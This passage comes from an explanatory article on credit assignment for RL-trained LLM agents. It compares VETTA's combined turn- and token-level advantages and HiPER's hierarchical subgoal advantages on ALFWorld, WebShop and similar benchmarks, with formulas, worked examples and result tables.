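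Even so, the evidence for combining the two levels is encouraging. On WebShop, an agent using a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.8 percent of tasks with residuals, compared with 68.0 percent for the best result with a single level of credit. When Chen, Yang and colleagues added the two advantages without subtracting the average, the agent succeeded on only 55.0 percent.

The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, however, and the best value was different for each task:

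| $\alpha$ | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 73.8% |

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that turn-level progress is clearer in ALFWorld, while exact wording matters more in WebShop's searches and selections. But each result comes from a single training run, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

With larger models, VETTA's lead over the better of the two single-level methods was mostly small. It was 1.2 points on both ALFWorld and WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, 1.5 points on ScienceWorld, and 6.8 points on Sokoban with sparse rewards. VETTA also used a much smaller critic, made from only the first two layers of the original model. This critic worked better than a full-sized one with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so part of VETTA's lead may come from the critic rather than the combined credit.

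### Decisions that span several turns

A turn can also be too small a unit. If an agent decides to look for a bug in the wrong part of a repository, every later turn may be a sensible step in a bad plan. Assigning credit to individual turns does not evaluate that decision separately from the steps that follow it.

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to state its plan explicitly. At the start of each turn, the model writes whether it will keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, then writes the subgoal and an action. The same model makes all three decisions. A subgoal lasts until the model replaces it, much like the subtasks that a context-folding agent opens and closes.

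Each decision has its own advantage. For the subgoal, HiPER treats all the turns it lasts as one long step. If subgoal $k$ starts in state $s_k$, lasts $d_k$ turns and earns a discounted reward of $\tilde r_k$ in that time, its residual is

$$\delta_k = \tilde r_k + \gamma^{d_k}V^{\text{plan}}(s_{k+1}) - V^{\text{plan}}(s_k),$$

where $V^{\text{plan}}$ is the critic's prediction when the agent is about to choose a subgoal. The exponent is the one from the theory of options, with time measured in turns. Suppose the prediction is 0.30 when a coding agent sets out to find a bug and 0.50 when it moves on to fixing it six turns later. Without a discount, the residual for the first subgoal is 0.20, even if some of the six turns were wasted.

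HiPER estimates each action's advantage by running GAE over the turns within a subgoal, using value predictions that depend on the subgoal. At the subgoal's last turn, it uses the planning value of the next state, so an action that prepares for the next subgoal also gets credit.

The choice between keeping and switching has the advantage

$$\hat A^{\text{switch}} = (q-\beta)\big[V^{\text{plan}}(s)-V^{\text{act}}(s,g)\big],$$

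where $q$ is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it did not, $\beta$ is the probability it gave to switching, and $V^{\text{act}}(s,g)$ is the predicted value of continuing with the old subgoal $g$. If switching had a probability of 0.3 and would raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6, the advantage is 0.07 for switching and −0.03 for keeping.

Peng and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds:

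| | PPO | GiGPO | HiPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 68.2% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 82.8% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion parameters | 68.7% | 75.2% | 83.3% |

Some of the largest gains came where credit for subgoals should help most. In ALFWorld tasks that require finding and placing two objects, the smaller model succeeded 91.3 percent of the time with HiPER and 76.4 percent with GiGPO. For the larger model, the rates were 95.5 percent with HiPER and 79.2 percent with GiGPO.

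These comparisons are better evidence for HiPER as a whole than for subgoal credit in particular. The other methods' prompts asked only for reasoning and an action, while HiPER's agents also had to state a subgoal every turn. The table also doesn't include a critic-based method that assigns credit by turn. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that one such method, Turn-PPO, solved 94.3 percent of ALFWorld tasks with the same 7-billion-parameter model, but differences in setup make that result hard to compare with HiPER's.

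### Fixed or learned boundaries

The best settings in these experiments varied so much between tasks that one fixed unit is unlikely to suit them all. VETTA's $\alpha$ ranged from 0.25 on ScienceWorld to 3 on WebShop, and the best weight for reasoning in ActFocus was three times as high on WebShop as on Sokoban. A developer can tune these settings for each benchmark, but a general agent may have to write a long proof and do a simple file lookup in the same attempt.

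HiPER shows that a model can learn at least some boundaries from the final reward alone. Early in ALFWorld training, the agent switched subgoals more and more often, but it later settled into keeping each one for several turns.

One disadvantage of learned boundaries is that they move as the policy changes. HiPER's critic must predict the value of choosing a new subgoal while the model is still learning when to choose one and what to write. APPO's score has a related weakness. Before the first update on a new batch, every importance ratio is 1, so $\Omega_i$ is the same for every token and can't help choose a branching point.

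The end of a turn is different because the environment determines what comes next. Within a turn, the true chance of success changes only through the model's own choices, but between turns it can also change by luck, such as when a search engine happens to return a useful page. A method that ignores this boundary can credit a decision for what was only luck. This is a reason to keep the boundary fixed, even if the method learns how to divide credit within or across turns.
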